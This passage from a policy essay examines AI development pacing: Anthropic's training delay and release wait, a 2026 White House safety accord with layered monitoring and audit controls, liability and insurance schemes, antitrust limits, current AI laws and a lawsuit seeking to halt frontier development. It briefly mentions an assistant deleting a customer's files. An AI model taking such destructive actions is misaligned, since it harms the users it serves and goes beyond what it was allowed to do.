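Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by less than its 14-day wait does. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay postpones them by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can start from better methods. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued the practice, because it would slow research after each new model.

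| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The second row also assumes that the wait covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

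Whether such a delay is enough depends partly on how far the United States is ahead of China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead, but less than half of a twelve-month one. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment research will take.

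### The White House accord

By then, American developers had made one joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI), which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang. Their companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits.

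| Layer | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; keep models from hacking other systems |
| 2 | Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| 3 | Independent outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes problems |

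The accord carries no penalties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the controls into law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

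It also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply fully and still race, as in Gan's model. Audits might make pacing easier if they let rivals check on each other, which Fudenberg and Koh found could sustain a slowdown. But under the terms Mascellino describes, the auditors report their findings to the company's own board, so a rival would learn nothing from them.

No Chinese developer signed the accord, so it does not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Microsoft did not sign either, although Microsoft's Nadella had supported Amodei's essay. The US government has separately taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow either country's developers.

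### Liability, insurance, testing and purchasing

A law can make caution more attractive without limiting speed. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 2 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. Three months of testing would cut the chance to 0.5 percent but cost the developer $100 million in lost sales. The tests would prevent $150 million of expected harm, so they are worth running, but a developer that never pays for the harm will skip them.

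Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat skipping the tests as careless, the developer expects to pay $200 million if it skips them and nothing if it runs them, so it will run them. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the $50 million of expected harm that remains after testing, which would discourage any release worth less than that to the developer. But if victims could prove the source of the harm only half the time, the tests would save a strictly liable developer just $75 million, and it would skip them.

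In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei favours a negligence standard, under which companies would be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care. He argues that complying with AI regulations shouldn't shield them from liability. He also argues that liability alone can't ensure safety. The largest accidents are a reason to agree, since the damages could exceed what a company is able to pay.

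Insurance turns a rare future loss into a regular premium, and an insurer can demand test results before setting the price. For accidents too large for insurers, American nuclear law offers a possible model. If the damage from an accident exceeds a reactor operator's own insurance, every other operator must contribute, and the total cover is about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would make developers pay for their rivals' carelessness and so give them a reason to want those rivals inspected. However, nuclear operators' liability is capped, and a cap for AI developers would leave the public exposed to losses from the worst accidents.

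Mandatory testing reduces the first-mover advantage. If two developers finish similar models on the same day, and one would test for 90 days and the other for 15, the more careful developer reaches the market 75 days later. A legal minimum of 60 days would cut the gap to 30 days, and a minimum of 90 would close it. But testing costs weigh most on small companies. A $20 million testing programme would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, compared with 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million in sales. Amodei's proposal would spare most start-ups by covering only developers near the frontier.

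Governments can also buy only from developers that meet certain safety standards, which creates demand for protections that private customers have little reason to pay for. This works best on developers that depend on government contracts. Government purchasing can also work against safety, as when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its model.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

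American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay products or limit training could easily look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because it might lead to unsafe work. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), it held that informal approval from officials did not protect oil companies either. A private agreement on release dates would therefore be risky even if the White House encouraged it.

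There are good reasons to suspect that AI developers that agreed to slow down might use the agreement to spend less on safety or keep prices high. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies had presented their work as cooperation on a public problem, but the government alleged that they were using it to avoid competing to solve it.

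Each developer can still slow down by itself, and rivals can lobby together for a law. They can usually also develop technical safety standards together, as the accord's signatories plan to do. The safest way to slow them all down would be a law or an agency's order that imposed the same wait on everyone, because the developers would not need to make a deal with each other.

### The laws in force and the lawsuit

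Existing laws mostly require frontier developers to manage and disclose risks. None sets a general limit on the pace of development.

| Law | Main duties of frontier developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
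| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The size of these fines affects how seriously a large developer has to take them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, whereas 3 percent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The state laws probably influence the largest developers more through publicity and lawsuits than through fines.

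The European Union has delayed other parts of its act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The same amendment banned apps that create sexualised images of people without their consent, and the European Commission began applying the ban on 2 December. Customers and investors had done little to protect the people in the photographs after the Grok scandal, so the ban introduced a penalty that the market had not imposed.

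The United States has no comparable federal law for frontier models. Trump has signed an order intended to curb state AI laws, but Parekh notes that states have kept passing them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, but a bill would normally need Trump's signature.

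On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

An order against all five companies would mean that none had to fear stopping alone, although developers outside the case could continue. The plaintiffs face a difficult task because judges rarely halt a whole line of research over harm that hasn't happened yet. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also show that they themselves lost money or property. Even if the suit fails, it could lead companies to warn the public less, because they would have seen their warnings used against them in court.

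### Would the market do better without these measures?

Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agency that could block training runs would itself hold a lot of power, and officials might use it against companies they disliked. A federal judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

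Delay can also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Lawmakers may also respond too slowly to be useful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and the EU's postponed rules support that description.

These are good arguments for narrow rules that an agency can revise quickly and companies can challenge in court. They are weaker arguments for having no rules, because competition gives developers little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. At the signing of the accord, Huang described safety as the way companies earn trust. A company does lose trust when its assistant deletes a customer's files, but customers may never learn which developer came close to causing a disaster.

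Existing antitrust law makes it harder for developers to agree on a slower pace, even when all of them would prefer it. Leaving the law unchanged therefore favours speed over coordination.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a useful test of what a company will do voluntarily. Anthropic had more revenue than any other company focused on frontier AI, had just raised $81 billion in its public offering, and had founders who could overrule its shareholders. Even under these favourable conditions, it began with a wait less than a quarter as long as the minimum Amodei thinks the law should require, though he may lengthen the company's wait after the trial.
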